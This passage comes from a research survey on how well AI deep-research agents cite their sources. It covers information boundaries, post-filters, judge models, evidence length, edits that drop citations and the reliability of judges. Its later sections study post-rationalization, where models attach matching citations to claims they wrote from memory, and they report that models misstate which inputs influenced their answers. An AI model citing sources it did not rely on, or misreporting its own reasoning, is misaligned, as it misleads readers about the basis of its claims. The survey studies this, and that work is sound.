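GPT-5.2 did much worse on MuSiQue, a set of 2,417 questions that require facts from two to four documents. It answered about 1,660 correctly, but 504 of those answers (30 percent) lacked at least one necessary citation. In these cases it cited one source too few on average, though 89 percent of the citations it gave were correct. Most other models also cited too few sources. They tended to cite the document containing the final answer and omit those needed for earlier steps.

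Neither safeguard would add the missing citation. A boundary could cause the problem by giving the writer the report of the coup without the document that names the capital. Checking each existing marker separately could miss the problem, because the cited document does report a coup on that date. To catch it, the judge has to check whether the sources cited for a sentence together establish the whole sentence.

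Buchmann and Gurevych also tested a method of correcting citations that combines the model's own citations with search scores and measures of the model's attention to each document. For Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue, this raised the share of necessary documents found from 76.1 to 85.4 percent. The method always selected one more document than the question required. A report-writing system would not have the required number, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. The method also needs access to the model's internal states.

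### Matching errors to safeguards

The table compares the two safeguards with a judge model that reads the source pages.

| Error | Information boundary | Post-filter | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source that does not exist or belongs to another section | Makes it less likely | Removes the marker | Catches most, at greater cost |
| Internal note code | Prevents it if the writer sees only source numbers | Removes it if it recognises the format | Can find the source |
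| Wrong or incomplete sources from the bound set | Prevents some, causes others | Misses it | Catches most |
| Invented or exaggerated claim with a permitted marker | Helps a little | Misses it | Catches most |
| Reliance on uncited input | Helps if all input has a source | Misses it | Can find a source |
| Missing marker | No effect | Misses it, and can add more | Catches it if it checks unmarked sentences |
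| Marker lost or changed in a later edit | No effect | Catches only out-of-set markers, if it runs again | Catches it only if it runs after the edit |

The boundary and the filter were designed to handle citations to sources outside the section, and they use fewer resources than a judge. But a judge can keep a source from another section if it supports the claim.

A simple program can also catch many invented web addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works, and the share of broken addresses fell below 1 percent for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. A program that deletes bad addresses does not depend on the model to act on the test results.

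**Note codes.** Giving the writer source numbers instead of note codes prevents it from copying the codes into the report. A judge could match a sentence containing a code to its source by meaning, but looking up the code is more reliable.

The writer can cite a source that is in the bound set but doesn't support the claim. The filter accepts every source in the set, so the judge has to detect the mismatch. A smaller set gives the writer fewer sources to confuse, but it can leave out one that supports the claim.

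**Invented claims.** Removing unrelated evidence gives the writer less material to mix up, but TrajectoryKit shows that a weak model can still invent a figure for a source it is permitted to cite. Word-for-word quotations keep earlier agents' inventions away from the writer. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included the claim that a US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users, which was not in any of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put a version of it in the report. A judge that compared the report with the researcher's notes would have approved the claim, so the check has to use the original pages.

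**Uncited input.** Requiring a source for every record in the evidence store removes one way for uncited claims to enter a report, but they can still enter a new section from the report's earlier text. The filter doesn't catch them because it checks only markers, not where the wording came from. A judge may find a source that supports the claim, but if there is none, the claim must be removed or left visibly uncited.

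Neither safeguard catches **missing markers**. Limiting the evidence does not make a writer cite it. The filter checks only existing markers, so it skips uncited sentences, and deleting a marker can leave another sentence uncited. An auditor that goes through every sentence, like Nomad's, can add the missing citations.

The entries for the model check assume that the judge is fairly accurate. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems assessed whether supplied papers closely matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims of a close match. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 wrong claims but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but losing a quarter of the correct claims would be a serious drawback of automatic deletion.

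Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a model with a stricter program that accepts a number only if the surrounding words also identify the result it came from. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers the program accepted, but it accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers. Given the same evidence, the model confirmed more of the genuine numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The researchers recommend using both. Most of the numbers the program did not accept were traceable, so a failed check should lead to a closer look instead of deletion.

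### Errors from later edits

A filter can only check the text that exists when it runs. In MS-Agent, a reporter model drafts the report and the orchestrator then edits it. The orchestrator accounts for 52.6 percent of the final errors, so a filter that ran between these two steps could miss many of them. Some of the errors are note codes already in the draft, which such a filter could remove.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested how five deep research agents handled requests to change a finished report. When the request was only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it," Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research returned a report with no citations 68 percent of the time. Even when the feedback concerned only formatting, 21 percent of its revised reports had no citations. A filter would not catch this error, because these reports have no citation markers to delete.

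The other agents did not fail this badly. LangChain's open-source agent added claims during self-reflection without a matching increase in supported claims. DR Tulu, an open model trained to write research reports, maintained its citation quality most consistently. These agents are from 2025, and newer ones may revise more carefully.

The researchers separately tested two fixes, turning the user's feedback into a detailed editing plan and giving the revision to another model, but neither reliably solved the problem. When users asked OpenAI's agent to change the content, the share of cited claims with support fell by 22 points without either fix, 26 points with the plan and 30 points with the other model. The plan did help DR Tulu with the same type of request, turning a loss of 4 points into a gain of about 1 point.

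A program could prevent the simplest citation losses by comparing the report before and after each edit. If a sentence has lost its marker but its wording is unchanged, the program can restore the marker. It could also reject any revision that removes every citation. Sentences that the model has rewritten are harder to handle because the old source may no longer support the new wording. They need another check against the source, followed by a final run of the filter.

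## Whether writers cite better with fewer sources or with more of each source

The amount of evidence a writer reads depends on the number of sources and the amount of text from each. The writer of the bus report's section on range could receive 8,000 characters of evidence as 20 sources of 400 characters each or as five of 1,600. An information boundary limits the number of sources, while a rule about quotation length limits the text from each. Writers cited worse with more evidence in some experiments and better in others, partly because the experiments changed different quantities.

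### Support falls as agents search more

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search. A program paired each cited sentence in the models' reports with the linked page and checked whether the link worked. A judge model then checked whether the page covered the same subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

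For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94 percent of the links worked. For all 11 commercial models, over 80 percent of the cited pages were on the right subject. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 24 percent of the time for the open-weights model OSS-120B to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the page supported the claim.

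| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models suffer from information overload, in which they still find suitable pages but have more trouble getting the facts right.

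The decline for GPT-5.4 is uneven, though. Support fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, by only 9 points between 10 and 100, and by another 20 points at 150. The paper does not give the number of reports or pairs behind each figure, but the percentages imply minimum sample sizes. For Claude at 10 calls, 92.3 percent of links worked and 74.4 percent of claims had support, which requires at least 39 pairs. For GPT-5.4 at 2 calls, 78.6 percent could be as few as 11 of 14. The real samples may be larger, but if they are this small, chance could explain much of Claude's decline, though not the 62-point fall for GPT-5.4.

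In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 had 47.7 percent support, higher than at any limit above 2 calls, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 54.2 percent, lower than at any limit. The exact percentages therefore seem to depend heavily on the questions and the setup.

The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. When a citation follows several uncited sentences, the program applies it to all of them. If it belongs only to the last sentence, the others can count as unsupported. Agents that search more may write longer paragraphs with one citation at the end, which would lower their scores even if they placed every citation correctly.

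### Why more searches need not mean more sources for the writer

The experiment changed how long an agent could search but did not control how many sources it had while writing. An agent allowed 150 calls can stop earlier, and Onweller and colleagues do not report how many calls it made at each limit.

Repeated searches also tend to find the same pages. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark based on published meta-analyses, measured this for the open-source agent GPT Researcher. When each search could return five articles, the agent's 13 searches returned 65, but only about 14 were distinct. When each could return 20, they returned 260, of which about 48 were distinct.

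Many systems then discard results before writing. In one VeriTrace configuration, a search for a single question returned about 580 results, and a small model passed about 148 pages to the reader. Zhao and colleagues then narrow the evidence further for each section. In a system like this, extra searches can add to the evidence store without giving any section's writer more to read.

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports from Asta, a research assistant for academic literature, and found no relationship between the number of relevant sources found and the number of references in the final report. In half of the queries, the report cited more publications than the search had identified as relevant.

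More searching may also lead an agent to make claims that are harder to support. An agent writing about electric buses might say only that cold weather reduces their range after two search calls, but compare the losses in six cities at different temperatures after 150. Citation support could therefore fall even if the agent is no worse at handling sources.

A better test would keep the planned claims the same and change only the sources given to the writer. Li and colleagues came closer to this in the WebWeaver comparison described earlier, but they changed the writing procedure along with the evidence.

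MetaSyn tested a single search pass on 12 tasks. The search returned either 5 or 200 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5.4 helped select the relevant studies. With 5 results, the search found 33.4 percent of the relevant studies and the final selection included 17.5 percent. With 200, the figures were 91.0 and 36.5 percent. The larger input roughly doubled the number of relevant studies selected, but the share of relevant studies selected from those the search had found fell from about 52 to 40 percent. Although the test measured selection rather than whether citations support claims, it shows why reducing the number of sources can improve accuracy and still make a report less complete.

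*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) found that the main advantage of deep research over simpler retrieval was in avoiding irrelevant evidence and connecting the rest to the report, rather than in finding more relevant evidence.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have successors, which may cope better with long searches. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* includes results for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 returned the most references of the seven models, averaging 20.6 per run, and extracted data from the literature more accurately than GPT-5.5 (39.9 percent versus 37.1 percent). This differs from the pattern Onweller and colleagues found across companies, where models that cited more tended to have less support. But the newer test did not vary the amount of searching or score support for each citation, so it does not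 show whether the decline persists.

### Giving a small model more of each source

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied the amount of text from each source. The writer was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks gave the model the title and abstract of a recent machine learning paper as a research question to answer in a short cited report.

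In one version, the model received papers that a search program retrieved from a fixed collection. In the other, it received the papers that the original authors cited. The model saw only the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each paper.

A separate model scored support, the share of cited claims that the cited paper established. Chaganti also measured the share of the original authors' references that appeared in the report. Chaganti calls this "citation recall", but ALCE's citation recall counts supported claims, so this measure is labeled "coverage" in the table. All figures are percentages.

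| Characters per source | Support, retrieved papers | Support, authors' references | Coverage, retrieved papers | Coverage, authors' references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| 800 | 55.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 62.7 |
| 1,200 | 57.2 | 52.4 | 39.4 | 60.5 |
| 1,500 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 39.6 | 60.4 |

With retrieved papers, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose by 13.5 points (95 percent interval 8 to 19) between 400 and 1,500 characters per source, with most of the gain by 800. The number of cited claims also rose slightly, from 19.2 to 20.7 per report, so the model did not improve its score simply by making fewer claims. Multiplying these averages by the support rates gives roughly 9 supported claims per report at 400 characters and 12 at 1,500.

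The likely reason is that the first 400 characters of a paper, about 60 words, often don't reach its results. The opening of the transit agency's trial report might describe the buses and the purpose of the trial but not the 32 percent loss of range. A writer that cites the report from this opening alone has to guess what the trial found.

Giving the model better sources did not improve support. When it saw 1,500 characters of each paper, support was almost the same for retrieved papers and the authors' own references. Coverage depended mainly on the search, which found only 43 percent of the authors' references. The model cited more than 90 percent of those it received, so showing it more of each paper could raise coverage only slightly.

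A second scoring model confirmed the gain, with support rising from 43.8 to 60.7 percent for retrieved papers. The two scorers agreed on about 75 percent of 9,226 claims, but Chaganti did not check either against human judgments on these reports.

The results come from one small model, one random seed and one collection of research papers. The program always started at the beginning of each paper, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more text from the benefit of reaching a more useful passage. The collection had only a title, an abstract and a snippet for 406 of the 1,062 documents, so a higher limit would have added little for those. This may partly explain why the gain slowed after 800 characters.

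The longest reference list would also have exceeded the model's input limit of 8,192 tokens. It had 35 papers, which at 1,500 characters each would come to 52,500 characters, or roughly 13,000 tokens. Chaganti does not explain what happened to lists that were too long.

More text helped this model, but its writing was still unreliable. Even in the best setting, 42 percent of cited claims lacked support and over half of all sentences had no citation.

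### Deleting weak claims after writing

Chaganti also tested three ways of repairing a draft that a separate model had checked: deleting the claims that failed, rewriting them, or attaching different citations. These tests used shorter reports and little text from each source, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the previous table. The last column multiplies support by coverage, and all figures are percentages.

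| Version | Support | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 43.7 | 38.5 | 16.8 |
| Weak claims deleted | 68.9 | 26.7 | 18.4 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9 | 29.9 | 19.7 |
| Citations reattached | 67.2 | 27.5 | 18.5 |

Deleting weak claims raised support by 25 points, but the reports then cited about 31 percent fewer of the authors' references. Some of the dropped papers probably contained useful evidence that the writer had described badly. In the bus report, deleting an exaggerated sentence about the trial could also remove the only mention of it.

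Chaganti concludes that no repair beats the original draft on the combined score, but the table shows small gains for all three, equal to 10 to 17 percent of the original score. The paper reports no significance tests for these gains. Rewriting had the highest combined score because it preserved more coverage, though the repairs differed little.

Repair can only work with what the writer put in the draft, whereas showing the writer more of each source can prevent some weak claims. In Chaganti's main experiment, it prevented some while coverage of retrieved papers stayed close to 40 percent.

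### When more text made citations worse

An older experiment found the opposite effect. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, asked models to summarise Chinese search results with citations. The models received either five short snippets or the full text of the same five pages, divided into numbered passages. The table shows the results, in percent, for the version of ChatGPT available in late 2023.

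| Input | Citation F1 | Sentences supported by their citations | Sentences supported by anything in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 snippets | 67.8 | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| Full pages in 11 passages | 58.2 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| Full pages in 20 passages | 51.3 | 65.2 | 86.5 |

With the full pages, ChatGPT wrote slightly more sentences that had support somewhere in the input, but it cited the right passage less often. The gap between the last two columns grew from about 10 points with snippets to 17 points with 11 passages and 21 points with 20 passages. These are in-set errors, so a post-filter would miss them. Two smaller models that Deng and colleagues trained for the task had even larger gaps.

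This contradicts Chaganti's result less directly than it seems to. The full pages averaged only 774 Chinese characters, so the input was not especially long, but the number of passages to choose from rose from 5 to 11 or 20. Chaganti gave each paper one label, however much of it the model saw. The search engine also picked the snippets, while Chaganti's program took the start of every paper.

Dividing the same text into 20 passages instead of 11 lowered citation F1 by 7 to 9 points across three models. Some of that loss may have come from splitting the evidence for one sentence across two passages, so that the model had to cite both. Still, the result suggests that giving every evidence record its own number makes citations less accurate, since the writer then has more markers to confuse.

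Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared short and long inputs on questions with known answers. Three open-weights models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under four conditions. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and each range covers the three models.

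| Input | Artificial test | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0–1 | 24–30 |
| All the text | 51–54 | 67–73 |
| Three retrieved extracts | 85–99 | 56–59 |
| Only the necessary passages | 90–100 | 77–80 |

In the artificial test, short extracts worked much better than the full text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the full text worked better because the extracts often lacked a necessary fact. The models also cited the necessary passages more accurately with the full text. Stronger search methods narrowed the gap, but the full text still worked better. The models did best on HotpotQA when they received only the necessary passages, which is what a perfect information boundary would provide.

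Xia measures how much of the possible benefit a model gets from a given input:

```
share of benefit =  score with this input − score with no evidence
                    ---------------------------------------------------------
                    score with necessary passages − score with no evidence
```

In a larger version of the artificial test, the share with the full text fell from 79–100 percent at 4,000 tokens to about 16 percent at 32,000. With retrieved extracts, it stayed above 83 percent at every length. Long inputs can therefore be a serious problem for models of this size, though newer and larger models may handle them much better.

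The same formula roughly estimates how accurate a boundary has to be. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B scored 30.1 with no evidence, 68.9 with all the text and 79.5 with only the necessary passages. A planner that chose either every necessary passage or nothing useful would have to succeed about 79 percent of the time to match the score with all the text, since (68.9 − 30.1) / (79.5 − 30.1) is 0.79. The figure is 75 percent for Gemma3-12B and 94 percent for Qwen2.5-14B.

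An incomplete selection usually still helps a little, so the real threshold is probably lower. The scores also measure answers rather than citations in reports. But the calculation shows that a boundary can do harm if the planner often omits something the writer needs, even when a shorter input would help.

### Are quotations of 200 to 500 characters long enough?

VeriTrace's quotations aren't necessarily too short, even though they are about as long as the text in Chaganti's shortest setting, where fewer than half of the cited claims had support. VeriTrace's reader model picks each quotation because it answers a particular question, while Chaganti's program took the start of each source. A 400-character quotation containing the 32 percent figure is more useful to the bus writer than the first 1,500 characters of the trial report.

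A short quotation can still omit an important condition. Suppose it says that range fell by 32 percent at −10 °C, but the previous paragraph explains that drivers ran the cabin heating at full power. The writer may then present 32 percent as the normal loss in cold weather. Such omissions seem fairly rare. Hirsch and colleagues found missing context in 3.8 percent of AI-Q's snippets and 6.4 percent of MS-Agent's. Replacing AI-Q's notes with snippets also raised citation precision, as described earlier.

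The writer may also receive several quotations from one page. In VeriTrace's run on government investment, markers had an average of 5.8 records each. If the writer received all of them, it would have about 1,200 to 2,900 characters from an average page. That is comparable to or longer than Chaganti's longest setting, although the quotations might overlap.

A system could reduce the risk of missing context by including the text around each quotation. For a section with 20 quotations of 500 characters, adding 500 characters on each side would increase the evidence from 10,000 to 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens of English, which current models can easily read. A program could find each quotation on the stored page and copy the surrounding text without another model call.

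Extra text from the same page is also less likely to cause drift than another source. If the writer uses a fact from the next paragraph, the page's marker is still correct. With a second source, the writer has to keep track of which fact came from which page. The main risk of longer extracts is that the writer will add claims outside the plan and repeat material from another section.

These experiments point towards giving the writer a few well-chosen sources with enough text to understand each one. None of the experiments tests that combination directly. To measure the effect of each change separately, a test could give the same writer the same planned claims with either 5 or 20 sources, and with either the quotations alone or the quotations and their surrounding text.

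### What a narrow bound set can leave out

Limiting each section's evidence can prevent comparisons across sections. For example, a section on costs might need to compare the range that electric buses lose in winter with the extra fuel that diesel buses burn. If the evidence on diesel buses belongs to another section, the writer can't make the comparison with correct citations. VeriTrace can plan for this by linking one section to several concepts, but the writer can't retrieve missing evidence for a useful comparison that comes up during drafting.

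The limit of two to five records per claim can also be too low. A sentence comparing six cities, each with its own study, needs at least six records, so the planner would have to split the comparison into two claims or leave out a city.

Some evidence suggests that a strict boundary doesn't prevent good analysis. With the same Qwen3.5-27B model, VeriTrace scored 56.1 for insight on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 51.3 for WebWeaver, whose writer has more freedom to retrieve sources. Most of VeriTrace's advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues removed four features of its research process but kept the boundary. The boundary therefore probably didn't produce the advantage, but even the reduced system wasn't clearly behind WebWeaver. VeriTrace's planners see findings from several concepts before the writing starts, so they can make some of the comparisons that the writers can't.

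A writer who sees only some of the sources can miss contrary evidence. Suppose the charging study also reports that another fleet lost only 18 percent of its range because drivers heated the buses before unplugging them. The study is assigned to the section on costs, so the writer of the section on range sees only the trial with the 32 percent loss. The writer reports that figure accurately and cites the right source. A judge model that checks the sentence against the trial will approve it, and no citation score will show that the report left out conflicting evidence.

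VeriTrace has two partial protections against this. If a finding from one search satisfies a criterion for another concept, the program can also file it under that concept, with a link to the search that produced it. However, Zhao and colleagues say that a finding almost always stays only with the concept that prompted the search.

VeriTrace also records contradictions between findings on the same criterion, including both claims, which one the system kept and why. The planner can use these records to revise its research, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe a step that passes them to the section writer. The quotation behind the rejected claim stays in the evidence store, but the writer receives it only if the section planner ties it to a claim, so a reader of the report may never learn that the sources disagreed.

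One solution would be to treat a contradiction as a single item of evidence. Whenever the planner selected one side, the program would add the quotation for the other side to the writer's input and its number to the permitted list. The bound set would grow slightly, and only where the sources conflict.

MetaSyn's results suggest that a model can easily overlook relevant evidence when it works from short descriptions. The search results contained 91 percent of the relevant studies, but the final selection included only 36.5 percent. Choosing studies for a meta-analysis is stricter than choosing sources for a report, but VeriTrace's section planner uses even less information than an abstract provides when it assigns sources from the index.

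A wrong assignment can also be hard to detect. If the writer has no suitable source for a claim, it may omit the claim, and the remaining citations can all be correct. Support scores would not reveal the omission because they count only claims that appear in the report. Chaganti's coverage measure could reveal it, but the measure requires a list of sources that a good report should cite, and most research questions don't have one.

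The planner would make fewer of these mistakes if it could read the quotations before choosing them. For an average section of the government investment report, it might have to read several dozen quotations or more, depending on the size of the pool. Alternatively, the writer could request another record when the ones it has don't support a planned claim. The program would supply the quotation, add its number to the permitted list and log the request. The post-filter would still work, but each request would give the writer another source to confuse with the others, so the system would need to limit the number of requests.

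## Whether a supporting citation shows what the writer relied on

A supporting citation doesn't prove that the writer relied on the source. Suppose the model that writes the bus report learned in training that cabin heating is the biggest drain on an electric bus in winter. It writes that sentence from memory, then adds marker 7 because the heating study in its bound set supports it. The citation raises recall and precision, but the model would have made the same claim even if the study had identified the battery as the main problem.

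Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this "post-rationalization". (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search.) They consider a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. A post-filter enforces a stricter version of the first condition and a judge model checks the second, but neither checks the third, whether the writer relied on the document.

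### Moving a few words to another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that chooses citations by meaning should not cite it.

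The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936) when the researchers had picked it at random. The rate was 57 percent for documents that the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and also measured how often the model cites the same passage without the added words, which the original test did not do. They used Qwen2.5-7B and copied four consecutive words from its answer into a passage it had not cited. The citation moved to that passage in 14.0 and 14.8 percent of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 percent on a third and 2.9 percent on questions about web text. Without the added words, the rate was zero. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited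 an article about him. After the researchers added words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

The comparison matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the model had cited before the change, so a later citation somewhere in the answer doesn't show that the change caused it. After the change, the model cited 79 to 90 percent of these passages somewhere in the answer, but only 11 to 20 percent on the matching sentence. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase, which should avoid this problem, but they ran no comparison to confirm it.

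Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. The correct passage usually stayed in the input, so the model may have read it, used it and then picked a citation marker by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage because it now contains the words of the claim and the model was told to answer from the passages.

The results are still worrying for a section with a bound set, because they show that a small change can move a marker from one permitted source to another. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B and found that its citations depend heavily on shallow cues, especially whether the document and the question mention the same people or things. All four sources on range mention the same buses, so that cue would hardly distinguish them.

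Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to help either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on web text.

### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test of reliance changes the source and checks whether the claim changes with it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has used the passages, while one that repeats the original has answered from memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number.

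By this test, the share of claims that came from memory rose with size among five Qwen2.5 models, from 1.2 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3 percent at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, 15.7 percent. For the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for other claims.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The table shows the percentage of claims from memory.

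| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change probably gives the best estimate. The test is also easy to get wrong. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not the titles, so models could still read the true year in a heading. Fixing this and excluding questions that contained the answer lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

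A model that can produce a fact from memory may still take it from its sources. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. This is why Abbas and colleagues could not build a useful detector of claims written from memory. Their best signal compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, which mostly shows what the model can produce from memory. At best, 45 percent of the claims it flagged came from memory. FACTUM, which uses the model's internal states, has a similar weakness.

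Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checks of support cannot detect reliance on memory, because their checking models did no better than chance. The conclusion is right for ordinary use, where the source agrees with the claim, but their experiment demonstrates it poorly. They had removed the original number from every passage, so none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory had support for its number in the cited passage, and a competent judge should have rejected them all. A simple search for the number would have done so, while accepting 96.5 percent of the cited claims that came from the passages. The chance-level result therefore reflects the weakness of the small checking models, which overlooked a wrong date, more than a limit of support checks.

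### Removing the source

Deleting a source is simpler than altering it, but the result is harder to interpret. If the model still makes the claim without the source, it may be using memory or another source with the same fact, but it may still have used the deleted source when that was available. Abbas and colleagues found that deletion only weakly separated claims based on memory from claims based on the passages.

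Deleting or replacing all the evidence gives a clearer result. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) replaced the evidence that medical agents had retrieved with irrelevant text. An agent trained only to give correct answers lost 5.18 points of accuracy, falling from 74.56 to 69.38 percent. A version trained to use its evidence lost 16.62 points.

Testing sources one at a time takes a lot of compute. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that removes each retrieved document in turn and labels it by whether the answer cited it and whether removing it changed the output. With ten documents, each question needs about 11 model runs. Faizan and Alharthi switched this step off when they evaluated all 7,405 questions, so they demonstrate it only on individual examples.

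Asking the model what it used would take less effort, but current models report this badly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 55 percent of these cases, but also credited the suggestion in 23 percent of cases where it had made no difference. Models might report their use of documents more accurately than their use of suggestions, but these results give little reason to trust their own accounts.

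### A test for one section

No test described here covers a full report with section-by-section evidence, but the same methods would work on one. Take the claim that range fell by 32 percent at −10 °C, with marker 4:

1. Keep the model, the section plan, the bound set and the earlier text fixed, and have the model write the section four times. Continue if the claim appears at least three times.
2. Change 32 to 27 everywhere the writer can see it, including the quotations, the planned claim and the earlier text. Adjust any related figures so that the source still makes sense.
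3. Have the model write the section four more times, and count how often it gives 27, 32, both or neither.
4. Restore the original evidence, then remove source 4 from the input and the permitted list. Take the figure out of the plan and the earlier text too, and write the section another four times.

Zhou and colleagues use thresholds that suit this test. They run the model four times without a piece of information. They treat the information as influential if the answer stays the same in at most one run, and as not influential if it stays the same in three or four. They don't score cases where it stays the same in two.

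If the writer keeps giving 32 percent in step 3, it is probably relying on memory. If it also gives 32 percent in step 4 and cites marker 7, it has attached a permitted source to a claim the source doesn't contain.

A useful variation is to change the number in the quotation to 27 but leave 32 in the section plan. A writer that reads the quotation should then give 27 or point out the conflict. VeriTrace's planner writes the claims without seeing the quotations, so a writer could copy the plan and add the listed markers without using the evidence. The finished section would look the same as one based on careful reading.

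An information boundary makes the test more practical, because the original figure could remain in fewer places. The test still requires a lot of writing. VeriTrace's report on government investment had 52 planned claims in eight sections, so testing each claim with four altered runs would mean writing 208 sections. Changing one figure in every claim at once would reduce this to 32, but the changes could affect each other. The method works best for numbers and names. For a claim about causes, someone would have to rewrite the source to reach a different conclusion.

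### Whether readers need reliance

A reader who only wants to verify a claim needs a source that supports it. If the trial report gives a 32 percent loss, it doesn't matter whether the writer learned the figure from the report or from training. Human authors also look up references for things they already know. Relying on a source doesn't make a claim true. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date in the passages about the first iPhone, a model followed the passages and answered that Apple released the phone in 1967.

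This reply is convincing for a single claim that the reader checks. But most readers check a few citations and trust the rest. If the writer relies on its sources, those few checks give some indication of how it handles evidence in general. If it writes from memory, its citations may be accurate on familiar subjects and much worse on recent or obscure ones, which it remembers less well. A writer that starts with an answer may also pass over sources that contradict it.

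Wallat and colleagues add that support can be hard to verify in law and medicine, where documents are complex. A reader who can't easily judge whether a long ruling supports a sentence has more reason to care how the writer arrived at that sentence. For most reports, though, support should come first, because readers can't rely on an unsupported claim, whatever sources the writer used.

### How well judges measure support

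Support scores come from judge models, which also make mistakes. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven sets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by their evidence. Even a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task had an average F1 of only about 80 percent across the two labels. Of more than 300 errors the researchers examined, about two-thirds came from overlooking details such as numbers and events. Another 26.8 percent arose because the judge was given only an extract, while the human annotators had seen the whole page.

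Newer judge models still disagree with one another. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) used six models to label citations from deep research. Their average Cohen's kappa on factual support was 0.67. A person settled 378 cases where the models disagreed, and each model matched that person's decision on support 43 to 67 percent of the time. These were the hardest cases, so the percentages do not measure the models' overall accuracy.

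Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. On a benchmark of general chatbot answers, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The judge used by Hirsch and colleagues agreed with people 76 percent of the time, and Chaganti's two judges agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time. These judges could therefore still make many errors.

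Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. *EJAI* (2026), which evaluates an AI system for environmental questions about data centers, had two people label each of 185 claims. Their kappa on whether the evidence supported the claims was 0.34, compared with 0.20 between GPT-4o and the people. Another judge, Astra, flagged 18 claims that GPT-4o had passed. Both people had accepted 15 of these, and 11 of the 15 involved the same question of scope. Agreement figures can't show whether Astra was too strict or the people missed a real exaggeration.

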